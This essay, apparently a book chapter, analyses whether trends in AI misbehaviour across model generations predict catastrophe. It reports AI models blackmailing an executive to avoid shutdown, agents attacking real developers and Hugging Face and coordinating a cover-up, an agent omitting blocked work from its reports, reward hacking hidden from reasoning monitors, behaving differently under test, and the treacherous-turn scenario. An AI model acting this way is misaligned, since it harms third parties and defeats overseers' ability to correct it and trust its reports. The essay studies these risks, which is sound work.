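The newer model misbehaves a tenth as often but does ten times as much harm in total. To keep total harm the same, the developer would have had to cut the rate of misbehaviour a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000.

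For a catastrophe, the average matters less than the chance that it happens even once. If each opportunity carries an independent probability p of catastrophe, the chance of at least one in n opportunities is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a one in 10 million chance of misbehaving at each opportunity, and it has 10 million opportunities, the chance that it misbehaves at least once is about 63%. If a better model cuts the chance per opportunity by two-thirds but has 100 million opportunities, the chance of at least one misbehaviour rises to about 96%.

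A more capable model can also do less harm in total, if its rate of misbehaviour falls fast enough. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe won't cause one however often it misbehaves. For example, the agent that drove its boat in circles for points was badly misaligned but posed no danger to anyone.

### The blackmail experiment

The best-known comparison across models is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Lynch, Wright and colleagues published through Anthropic in June 2025. They tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers at a fictional company, where each model had access to company email and could send messages without human approval. In the main scenario, they instructed the model to promote American industrial competitiveness. Emails in its inbox then showed that the company was changing its strategy, that an executive planned to shut the model down that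 afternoon, and that the same executive was having an affair.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Blackmail almost disappeared in a control version where the model read about the same affair, but the company's goals were not changing and it had no plan to replace the model. Telling the models directly not to do such things reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it.

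A month earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 had described extreme actions like blackmail as rare and hard to elicit, but more common than in the company's earlier models. We would expect this if misbehaviour grows with capability, because a weak model might read the same inbox without inferring that it could use the affair as leverage.

Weeks later, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at Britain's AI Security Institute challenged this whole line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared studies of scheming to the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers were fond of their animals, relied on striking anecdotes and rarely asked how often impressive sequences of signs would occur by chance. The effort collapsed after one of them, Herb Terrace, reviewed his videos of a chimp named Nim and saw that the trainers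 had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers prompt language models in much the same way. They point out that, according to the blackmail study's supplementary materials, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The experiment therefore shows that models are capable of blackmail, but it shows little about their propensity for it, meaning how often they would do it in a less contrived situation.

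They also argue that a result often seems menacing because of the story built around the test. A model told to recommend one dessert may waver when it then reads that another is better. Formally, this is the same result as wavering between finishing a task and shutting down, but nobody would call the dessert case a threat to humanity. They compare a model in such a scenario to an actor who improvises a convincing gangster. The performance doesn't reveal what the actor wants or how they behave offstage.

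The critique is right that the 96% rate doesn't predict how often Claude Opus 4 would behave this way in a real office. Its complaint that many studies lack controls applies less to this experiment, since Lynch and colleagues ran versions without the threat. But those controls can't answer the main objection, because the versions without the threat also lack the storyline.

A contrived test has an advantage in measuring a trend across generations, because every model faces the same contrivance. If a later model doesn't misbehave where an earlier one did, something has changed, even if neither rate means much alone. It is hard to know what changed, though, because more capable models are also better at guessing where a scenario is leading. A rising rate of blackmail could mean that models are becoming more inclined to misbehave, or that they are better at recognising what the scenario suggests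 they do.

Summerfield and colleagues say that nobody knows how a model's capability is related to its propensity to misbehave, or how either grows with model size. One of their own examples supports this view. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of games and DeepSeek R1 in 8%. The two models came out within months of each other, and a difference in ability is unlikely to explain a ninefold gap.

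The usual reply to the critique is that real incidents followed. Anthropic (2026), in its account of further simulations, cites an agent that published a personal attack on a matplotlib maintainer who had rejected its code, and calls the case a real-world warning sign. The case weakens the criticism that the evidence is artificial, but it doesn't show how often agents behave this way, because nobody knows how many others had their code rejected that month and didn't retaliate. Summerfield and colleagues had anticipated this kind of evidence. They write that if a tennis player calls one good serve out, we can't tell cheating from a mistake until we know whether it keeps happening.

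Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in the original test. The blackmail rate for Anthropic's models fell from 96% to zero in about five months, while the models became more capable. This refutes the simplest version of the fear, that misbehaviour rises with capability whatever developers do.

The score of zero on the blackmail scenario is weaker evidence that the models became safe. The scenario was famous by then, and Anthropic was training against the behavior it had exposed. According to the same post, training on scenarios close to the test lowers the blackmail rate but does little to improve behavior in other tests, which is why the company moved to broader training. Anthropic also kept looking for other kinds of misalignment. In the summer of 2026 it ran new simulations on models from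 six developers, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's DeepSeek V4.

### Real targets in July 2026

On July 28, 2026, a year after *Lessons from a Chimp*, the institute where its authors worked discovered that some agents it was testing had targeted real people and organizations. According to the institute's account, quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, it had given several models the same cybersecurity challenge and run it 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet. There were 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

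Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The institute also stressed that the test was unlike commercial use. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, and without some of the safeguards on the version it sells to the public.

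Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, an alarming rate for attacks on strangers. Anthropic had also searched its own records after four other incidents, in which Claude attacked real systems during security tests. An automated search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed them all and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, a much lower rate of about 1 in 2.3 million.

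One figure is almost 200,000 times the other, and both may well be accurate. They differ mainly in how often the model had an opportunity to misbehave. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests by the same outside partner, which had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and had then connected it to the internet by mistake. Most of the other transcripts probably gave the model no comparable chance to attack anybody. To estimate a rate of misbehaviour, we would have to divide by the number of real opportunities, which nobody has counted. A company can therefore make the rate look low by dividing by all its transcripts, and a critic can make it look high by dividing by the runs of one bad test.

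The institute later replayed its scenario with other models, which is about as close as any of the 2026 incidents came to a controlled comparison across model generations. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less and more often said they were being tested. Training may have made them more considerate of strangers, or they may have attacked less because they recognized a test. Telling Mythos 5 itself that the target was a real and unrelated person didn't lower its attack rate.

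The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, also in July, was much larger. OpenAI published its findings on August 26, together with reports from two independent research organizations (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The organizations were METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of them. Investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

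METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) adds that the about 1,200 agents on the secret message boards exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days.

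The agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI took a week or more after the first misbehaviour to work out that the agents were its own, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The lasting damage was small. Hugging Face had to rebuild some of its machines but found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports. Within days, two members of Congress cited the attack in a bill that would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems.

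The attack is mostly evidence about how much damage models can do. It showed that models OpenAI was testing could break into a well-run technology company and keep going for days. Few people could have been sure of that beforehand. One of the investigators, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last one we get.

The incident is much poorer evidence about the rate. Nobody had put earlier models in the same situation in the same numbers, so we can't tell whether they were better behaved or just less able. The 1,200 agents weren't independent trials either, because they were sharing files, and once a few had started, the rest had an example to follow. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports the researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents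 become more capable. The researchers were well informed and had seen the evidence first-hand, but their view is a forecast rather than a measured trend.

### A model that OpenAI withheld

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

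This is the clearest case in the 2026 record of a newer model behaving worse than a company was prepared to accept. The safeguards also worked, since the tests found a problem and OpenAI abandoned a launch because of it. Anyone who takes the episode as proof that models are getting worse should also lower their estimate of the chance that a bad model reaches the public.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) compares it with GPT-6 Astra, the last flagship before the shelved one. The two scored about the same on most alignment tests. The new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

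Failing to mention a missing file is usually trivial next to blackmail, but supervisors rely on an agent's reports, so an agent that leaves out what went wrong is harder to supervise than one that openly oversteps. Combining the two results into a verdict that the model is slightly better or slightly worse would be a mistake, because the three quantities apply to each kind of misbehavior separately. OpenAI hasn't published how much harm either kind does when it happens at work.

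Withholding a model also distorts the public record. Suppose three successive models misbehave in 2%, 4% and 1% of tests, and the company withholds the second. Anyone who looks only at the released models sees the rate fall by half, and misses that the company's training sometimes doubles it and that its tests caught the increase this time. Alignment tests are also noisy, so a model that passes has probably been a little lucky, and its true rate of misbehaviour is likely to be somewhat higher than its score. Models that meet a stricter standard will have had more of this luck.

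Outsiders wouldn't normally know that a withheld model existed. They know about GPT-6.1 Astra because the press found out and OpenAI confirmed it.

### When a falling rate is misleading

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's newest models, describes a small experiment in which the visible signs of misbehaviour and the misbehaviour itself moved in opposite directions. The experiment studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut without doing the task. A model that reasons in writing before it answers will often discuss the shortcut, so researchers can read the reasoning and count how often this happens.

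In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that usually indicate a hack became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

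Together, these figures imply that silent hacks became about four times as common. For every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 were silent. If the total rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end, of which about 46 were silent. Someone monitoring the run by searching for suspicious words would have reported a 61% improvement even though the model was cheating more.

The 26% is an indirect measure, so the fourfold figure is rough. The run was also small and wasn't part of any model Google released. But in a similar run where the penalty did not apply to the written reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. That makes it fairly likely that the penalty caused the silence. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

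The same thing can happen without an accident. If a developer sees an embarrassing behavior in a model's written reasoning and trains the model until it disappears, the training may have removed the behavior or only the mention of it, and the published rate falls either way. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the Google passage alongside an observation that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the test that measures it didn't exist yet. Part of the apparent trend in misbehavior therefore reflects which tests researchers had thought of at the time.

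Models that recognize tests cause a related problem. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. If a model with these rates suspected a test in 10% of runs, its overall blackmail rate would be about 50%. If the next model had the same two rates but suspected a test in 90% of runs, its overall rate would be about 11%. The measured rate would fall by almost four-fifths without any change in how the models behave when a situation seems real.

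This matters for 2026 because models seem increasingly to suspect that they are being tested. The newer Claude models in the British replays voiced this suspicion more often, and the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. Some researchers fear that a sufficiently capable model would behave well on purpose until it no longer had to. But the problem with the scores doesn't depend on that, because a model with no long-term plan may still act differently in a test simply because it has learned what a test looks like.

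Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better, either. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, some models reasoned that they were being tested on their ability to deceive and should pass, so the test overstated their misbehaviour. The same work found more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3.1 than in Gemini 3.0 or 2.5, which looks like growth with capability. But deleting phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" from the scenario reduced sabotage, so the wording caused some of the misbehaviour. A reader of the work asked whether the increase meant that the newer model was less well aligned or just better at spotting an opportunity to scheme. A single score can't settle that question, which applies to nearly every comparison of this kind.

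### How fast capability is growing

Capability is easier to track than misbehaviour. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. It pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a large set of tasks as quickly as they can, then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon.

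The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, a pace that would multiply it tenfold in a year.

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone, since agents usually finish much faster. It also doesn't mean that the agent can do half of what an employee does in that time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions, and the people METR times are new to the project. Success is also uneven across tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third,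 always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The speed of this growth is the best-measured trend in the argument. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

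How far the trend carries over to ordinary work is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google released on work inside their own companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that the gap is widening. Judgment also lags behind coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The newest models had still improved from clearly inadequate to borderline within a year.

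The gap should reassure people who worry about a catastrophe that requires months of planning in the messy real world. It is less reassuring about hacking, which is software work with a clear measure of success, so it is close to METR's tasks.

No one measures potential damage directly. A horizon ten times as long could mean ten times the damage, hardly any more, or the difference between failing to take over a network and succeeding. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a benchmark can rank models reliably without showing how much better one is than another, because a small increase in score may reflect a large increase in what the model can do. The same is true of misbehaviour scores. A model that scores 2% on an alignment test is probably better behaved than one that scores 4%, but it isn't necessarily half as dangerous.

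Opportunities for misbehaviour are certainly increasing, though only the AI companies know how fast. The rate of misbehaviour is the worst measured of the three quantities. Each developer uses its own tests and changes them as models become too capable for them, and most public results are about models that passed.

If potential damage grew in proportion to the time horizon, which is a guess, the rate of misbehaviour would have to fall roughly tenfold every year to keep the expected harm per opportunity constant. It would have to fall faster to keep total expected harm constant as customers assigned more work to agents. Claude's rate of blackmail fell more than tenfold a year, though on a test that Anthropic knew well. On most of OpenAI's alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra. Amodei's assumption of constant misalignment is much too pessimistic for the Claude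 result and about right for the OpenAI results.

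## Why a trend may not hold for more capable systems

Every measurement of misbehavior so far comes from AI systems that people were able to stop. Many writers, including some who expect a catastrophe and some who dismiss the idea, think a system capable of causing one would differ in kind from current systems. If these writers are right, the measurements are poor evidence about such a system, whether they look alarming or reassuring.

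El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that invented facts, bias and flattery are ordinary flaws of statistical systems and not evidence for a coming superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building superintelligence would kill everyone. But they also doubt that results from weak systems carry over to strong ones, and they use this against optimists who point to well-behaved models.

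How much present harms matter then depends on how likely a qualitative change is:

P(catastrophe) = P(change) × P(catastrophe if change) + P(no change) × P(catastrophe if no change)

Suppose one person gives a qualitative change a 50% chance, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it happens and 1% if it doesn't. Their overall estimate is 10.5%. Another person agrees on the 20% and the 1% but gives the change only a 2% chance, so their overall estimate is about 1.4%. After a bad year of AI incidents, both raise the 1% to 3%. The first person's overall estimate rises to 11.5%, an increase of about a tenth, while the second person's more than doubles, to about 3.3%.

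Oddly, then, present harms should most affect the views of people who expect AI to remain roughly the kind of thing it is now. The calculation assumes that present incidents are not evidence about what would happen if AI became a different kind of thing. Anyone who believes the same lasting cause would be behind both will reject that assumption.

### Changes that could break a trend

The most dramatic change would be an AI system, or a group of them, becoming able to win a conflict with people. Before that point, an AI that turns on its developers loses, and they learn from the attempt. After that point, an AI has a new reason to try, and there may be nobody left to learn from it. This change could happen even if the AI's abilities grow smoothly, just as a political party that gains one seat at a time can pass laws alone once it has a majority.

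If an AI can tell when people are observing it, the measurements behind a trend would be the first thing to become unreliable. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful that models have situational awareness, which includes knowing what they are and what situation they are in. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, they assessed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged such awareness "weakly implausible". The best-designed study found evidence against it, and the positive results could reflect memorized facts. Both findings can be true, because a model may recognize the look of a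 test without understanding much about itself. That recognition is enough to make this year's test scores hard to compare with last year's.

AI that improves AI would mainly change how quickly new generations of models arrive. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, which would do the same, and so on. Someone who measured how misbehavior changes from one model generation to the next could correctly predict misbehavior in the next ten generations and still be wrong by years about when they arrive. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress before 2030 slows, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

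People could also come to rely on AI too heavily to stop using it, even if no AI ever resists them. Companies under competitive pressure could hand over important decisions to systems they trust, and those decisions could become too complex or opaque for anyone to check. Uuk and colleagues call this passive loss of control and leave it out of their assessment. Noticing a harm would no longer lead to fixing it, because by then switching the systems off might do more damage than leaving them on. This change would be the hardest to notice, since no company or government would make a single decision to bring it about.

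### Bostrom's treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains the classic argument that a trend may break as systems become more capable. In the passage, also published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he tells a story in which people reason carefully from good data and reach a disastrous conclusion.

In the story, AI systems gradually take over driving, factory work and some military jobs. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a drone fires at civilians. Investigators trace accidents like these to errors of judgment by the AI, so engineers build smarter systems with more common sense. Cars then crash less often and military robots kill fewer bystanders. Alarmists keep predicting disasters that don't happen. After years, people conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

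Then researchers build an AI with general intelligence and test it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the outside world. It behaves well, and the smarter they make it, the better it behaves. This fits everything people have learned about AI, and whole industries and many scientific careers depend on going ahead. The researchers let the system out, and it destroys humanity.

The inference fails because intelligence affects harm from mistakes differently from harm from conflicting goals. A smarter self-driving car misjudges distances less often, so it brakes too late less often. But an AI whose goals conflict with its developers' has a reason to behave well while they can shut it down, and a smarter AI is better at recognizing that reason. Once the AI is strong enough to resist them, it no longer has that reason. Bostrom calls the resulting change in behavior the treacherous turn.

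The treacherous turn can happen even if the AI doesn't plot from the start. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can only do this by giving helpful answers, being charming and earning money. It gets better at all three as its abilities grow, until it is clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would work better. Its goal is the same throughout, and every observation before that point is encouraging.

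In this story, harm falls before the catastrophe, so anyone watching the trend line would have grown more confident each year until it happened. Someone who fears a treacherous turn therefore has no particular reason to expect harms to rise beforehand, and can't take much comfort if they fall. Claude's blackmail rate fell from 96% to zero, which is what we would see whether training had made the models better or they had learned to recognize the test.

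This makes the argument hard to refute and also limits what it can prove. If a treacherous AI and a trustworthy one behave identically in every test, good behavior in those tests isn't evidence for either (the likelihood ratio is 1). Any reason to believe an AI is treacherous then has to come from something other than its behavior, such as a theory of what training produces. Bostrom's story shows that a disaster could follow a reliable safety record, but not how likely a disaster is.

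The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because keeping up lies quickly gets complicated. The reference entry *Treacherous Turn* calls his alternative a "sordid stumble," in which an AI with bad goals gives itself away while it is still too weak to do much damage.

The 2026 record looks more like Goertzel's stumble. OpenAI's agents used secret message boards to plan a cover-up of the Hugging Face attack, and investigators later read the messages. But people only find out about deceptions that fail, which is part of why the record is full of clumsy ones.

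### Tests before and after

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) wishes that AI safety research worked like car safety research, and gives four reasons why it may not. Carmakers can crash test cars before anyone drives them, and drivers can try out a new model on quiet roads. If something still goes wrong, the usual result is a few accidents and a recall.

Holden Karnofsky names one problem with measuring AI safety after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who doped through seven Tour de France wins but looked clean while many of his rivals failed drug tests. Suppose developers notice a model deceiving them, retrain it, and then find fewer deceptions. The model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving them or at judging when it would get caught.

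Karnofsky illustrates his second reason with *King Lear*, in which two of Lear's daughters flatter him while he is dividing up his kingdom and show their contempt once they have it. Good behavior under someone else's power is weak evidence of how someone will behave once they have power themselves. Even a simple device can behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed its engines to run their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Independent testers could measure a Volkswagen's emissions on the road, but nobody can responsibly test an AI by giving it a real opportunity to overthrow humanity.

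The third reason was that the systems worth studying didn't exist yet, so researchers were like doctors who could experiment only on mice. In 2022 Karnofsky wasn't sure that an AI could learn to deceive its supervisors even if someone trained it to. This reason is now largely out of date, because researchers have many examples of models that deceive and can test remedies on them. Karnofsky expected the problem to be temporary, but he worried that by the time it ended, companies would be moving too fast for the research to keep up.

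His last reason is that AI may become far more capable than people, and nobody has experience with anything like that. He compares preparing for it to preparing for contact with extraterrestrials, and says he isn't highly confident either way about how it would go.

The King Lear problem is central to Yudkowsky and Soares's case. *Resources for Chapter 10*, on their book's website, describes the task as getting useful work out of a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe. Developers have to solve this before the AI can kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, and the solution has to keep working after it can.

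Another part of their supplement, quoted in the discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, uses a co-worker named Bob to explain the difference. Someone considering making Bob dictator of a country might first make him mock dictator of a town. But people in the town are watching him and can still beat him up, and he can't order the army to intimidate parliament, so his good behavior there is poor evidence about what he would do with an army.

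Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes get things right the first time in conditions they could not test, as with some space probes. Those engineers had strong theories with which to predict what would happen. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI researchers have nothing comparable, since applying any lesson from a weak AI to a superintelligence depends on an untested theory of how the AI's mind would change as it became more capable.

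This doesn't necessarily conflict with Soares's claim that the death of Adam Raine was a warning about superintelligence, because failing at an easy task can be strong evidence about a hard one even when success is weak evidence. Suppose developers who will eventually control a superintelligence have a 95% chance of controlling today's chatbots, and developers who will eventually fail have a 60% chance. Failure with chatbots is then eight times as likely (0.40 ÷ 0.05) among developers who will fail later, so it raises a 50% estimate of eventual failure to about 89%. Success lowers the same estimate only to about 39%.

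So Soares can worry more about failures than he relaxes about successes without contradicting himself. But he has to give successes some weight, because otherwise failures would have none either. Critics suspect that he and Yudkowsky give successes none. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* quotes the complaint that they offer no theory that data could refute. In the discussion of *A non-review*, someone asked what evidence from current AI would change the pessimists' expectations. One participant wanted to see models that almost never lie in their written reasoning, delete a codebase or trigger psychosis. That is a fair test, and current models fail it. But another participant warned against aiming for zero, since researchers with that goal will treat every falling rate as progress.

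### The case for gradual change

In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Boaz Barak (2025), who works on AI safety at OpenAI, argues that the book divides the world too sharply into before and after. Capabilities have grown exponentially but without sudden jumps, and AI is superhuman at some things but still poor at others. He expects different skills to pass the human level at different times rather than all at once. People will also have better AI for defending themselves and studying the risks. Above all, he expects many more accidents, some of them serious, well before an AI could kill everyone, so "we have more than one chance to get it right."

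Defenders of this view extend the story of Bob. Between the mock town and a country, Bob would work as an intern, then a manager, then perhaps a real mayor, with new versions of him taking each job. For the disaster to come without warning, all those Bobs would have to hide their intentions perfectly, even though they still make mistakes at everything else.

Yudkowsky replies that smooth progress doesn't help if the last step still differs from all the others. Both sides can be right about capabilities and still disagree about behavior, because behavior can change suddenly even when the underlying abilities grow slowly.

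A comment on *A non-review* makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose that AI systems that scheme can reliably hide it once they pass capability level X, and can take over once they reach level Y. If Y is far above X, researchers can study only the schemers that are bad at hiding, and have to hope that what they learn still works at Y, on schemers no one has ever caught. If Y is below X, some AI systems will probably attempt a takeover before they can hide their intentions well, giving people a warning, though possibly a terrible one.

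Nobody knows whether AI systems will learn to hide their misbehavior reliably before or after they become able to win a conflict with humans. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were well below both thresholds, which is some evidence that real failures come before reliable concealment. The attack isn't evidence about how far apart the two thresholds are.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject published probabilities of extinction, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society gradually. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products and adopting those products. Adoption depends on how fast people, companies and laws can change. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers.

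This matters for catastrophe because, on their account, a system has to work well in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. An AI that took instructions too literally would fail long before it controlled a power grid. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can work on throughout a system's life. They would also rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than rely entirely on preventing one.

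Their account fits businesses well, and the slow spread of AI into ordinary work supports it. It fits the July 2026 attack less well, because nobody gave OpenAI's agents access to Hugging Face's servers. An agent that can break into systems doesn't need to earn trust first. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't claim that AI must stay normal. In a joint article later in 2025 with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI takeover, they agreed that AI matching people in all areas would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future.

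### Checkpoints

If danger builds up gradually, people should get several chances to stop it. Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in Noema that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centers, and that a superintelligence would presumably understand this and want to preserve us. It could do without humans only if mining, shipping, chipmaking and power generation all ran without them, and each major step toward such an economy would be a chance to stop. Governments would also have to build autonomous weapons of mass destruction before those became a threat, which would be another chance to stop. They concluded that we will know in advance when the danger is becoming real.

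Swoboda and colleagues set this out as a formal argument. Its premises are that a dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints, and that people could intervene at each one. They add two checkpoints to those in Noema: the decision to build a superintelligence at all and the option of switching it off.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints would stop a superintelligence once it exists. They argue that it could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people into helping it, break into military networks and keep copies of itself in many places. They are probably right about the off switch, but their argument is less convincing about physical resources, because being very good at trading and persuasion doesn't by itself keep a chip factory running for years after the staff are gone. They define a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds people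 in nearly every field and then infer that it would overcome each obstacle, so their conclusion depends largely on that definition.

The remaining checkpoint, which they consider the most promising, is the decision not to build a superintelligence. It requires people to recognize that they are about to build something dangerous and agree not to build it. New models have had abilities that developers didn't predict, and experts disagree about what would count as a warning. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined it.

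Events in 2026 give some support to each side. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on its own alignment tests, which is the kind of intervention Richards and his co-authors had in mind. It was the easiest kind, since it involved one company and one product. OpenAI released a successor two months later. A checkpoint is useful only if people realize in time that they have reached it, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI needed a week or more to work out that the attacking agents were its own.

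### A dilemma for the trend-line argument

The trend-line argument has a problem whichever side is right about gradual change. If a catastrophe requires a qualitative change, present harms aren't early points on a trend that leads to it. The catastrophe would be more like what Sornette calls a dragon king, an extreme event that arises through a different process from ordinary events. If no such change is necessary, present harms are part of the trend, but so are the repairs, lawsuits, regulations and better models that follow them, and anyone who projects the harms into the future has to project these corrections too.

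People who make the trend line argument usually defend it by appealing to a shared cause. A present harm and a future catastrophe might look nothing alike but both result from, for example, developers' inability to control what training produces. This defense works only if later developers use much the same methods, their fixes for small harms leave the cause in place, and the cause leads to serious harm in much more capable systems.

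The first condition is plausible for the next few years, because companies are still scaling up and refining the same basic approach. If superintelligence needs a completely different approach, present failures are weaker evidence about it. But superintelligence is then probably also further away, and developing today's systems is less risky, as one defender of gradual change points out in the discussion of *A non-review*.

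The evidence on the second condition is mixed. Anthropic's narrow training against blackmail hardly improved its models' behavior in other situations, which suggests the cause remained. Broader training improved it more.

The third condition is the hardest to test because the same cause can have different effects as a system becomes more capable. In Bostrom's example, an AI always has the flawed goal of making its sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers while it is weak, then implants electrodes in the sponsor's brain once it is strong enough. Greater capability could also remove a harm. An AI that deletes files because it misunderstands instructions may stop doing so when it understands them better.

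A present harm can be relevant to a future catastrophe if both have the same cause. But a shared cause doesn't justify extrapolating a trend, because we can't infer from the number of today's failures how often that cause will produce a disaster, or when.

A trend may also fail to hold if models improve too fast for society to keep up, even when no model is much better than the last. In an earlier essay, *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak considers the idea that safety will take care of itself because customers will pay for it once the stakes are high enough. He sees some truth in this, but warns that markets and other human systems take time to adapt, and that the technical work takes time too.

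The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force about 40 months later, in August 2024. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would double about 11 times in 40 months, a 2,000-fold increase. Nobody knows whether that pace will last, but even a fraction of that growth would make the systems lawmakers had in mind obsolete before the rules took effect.

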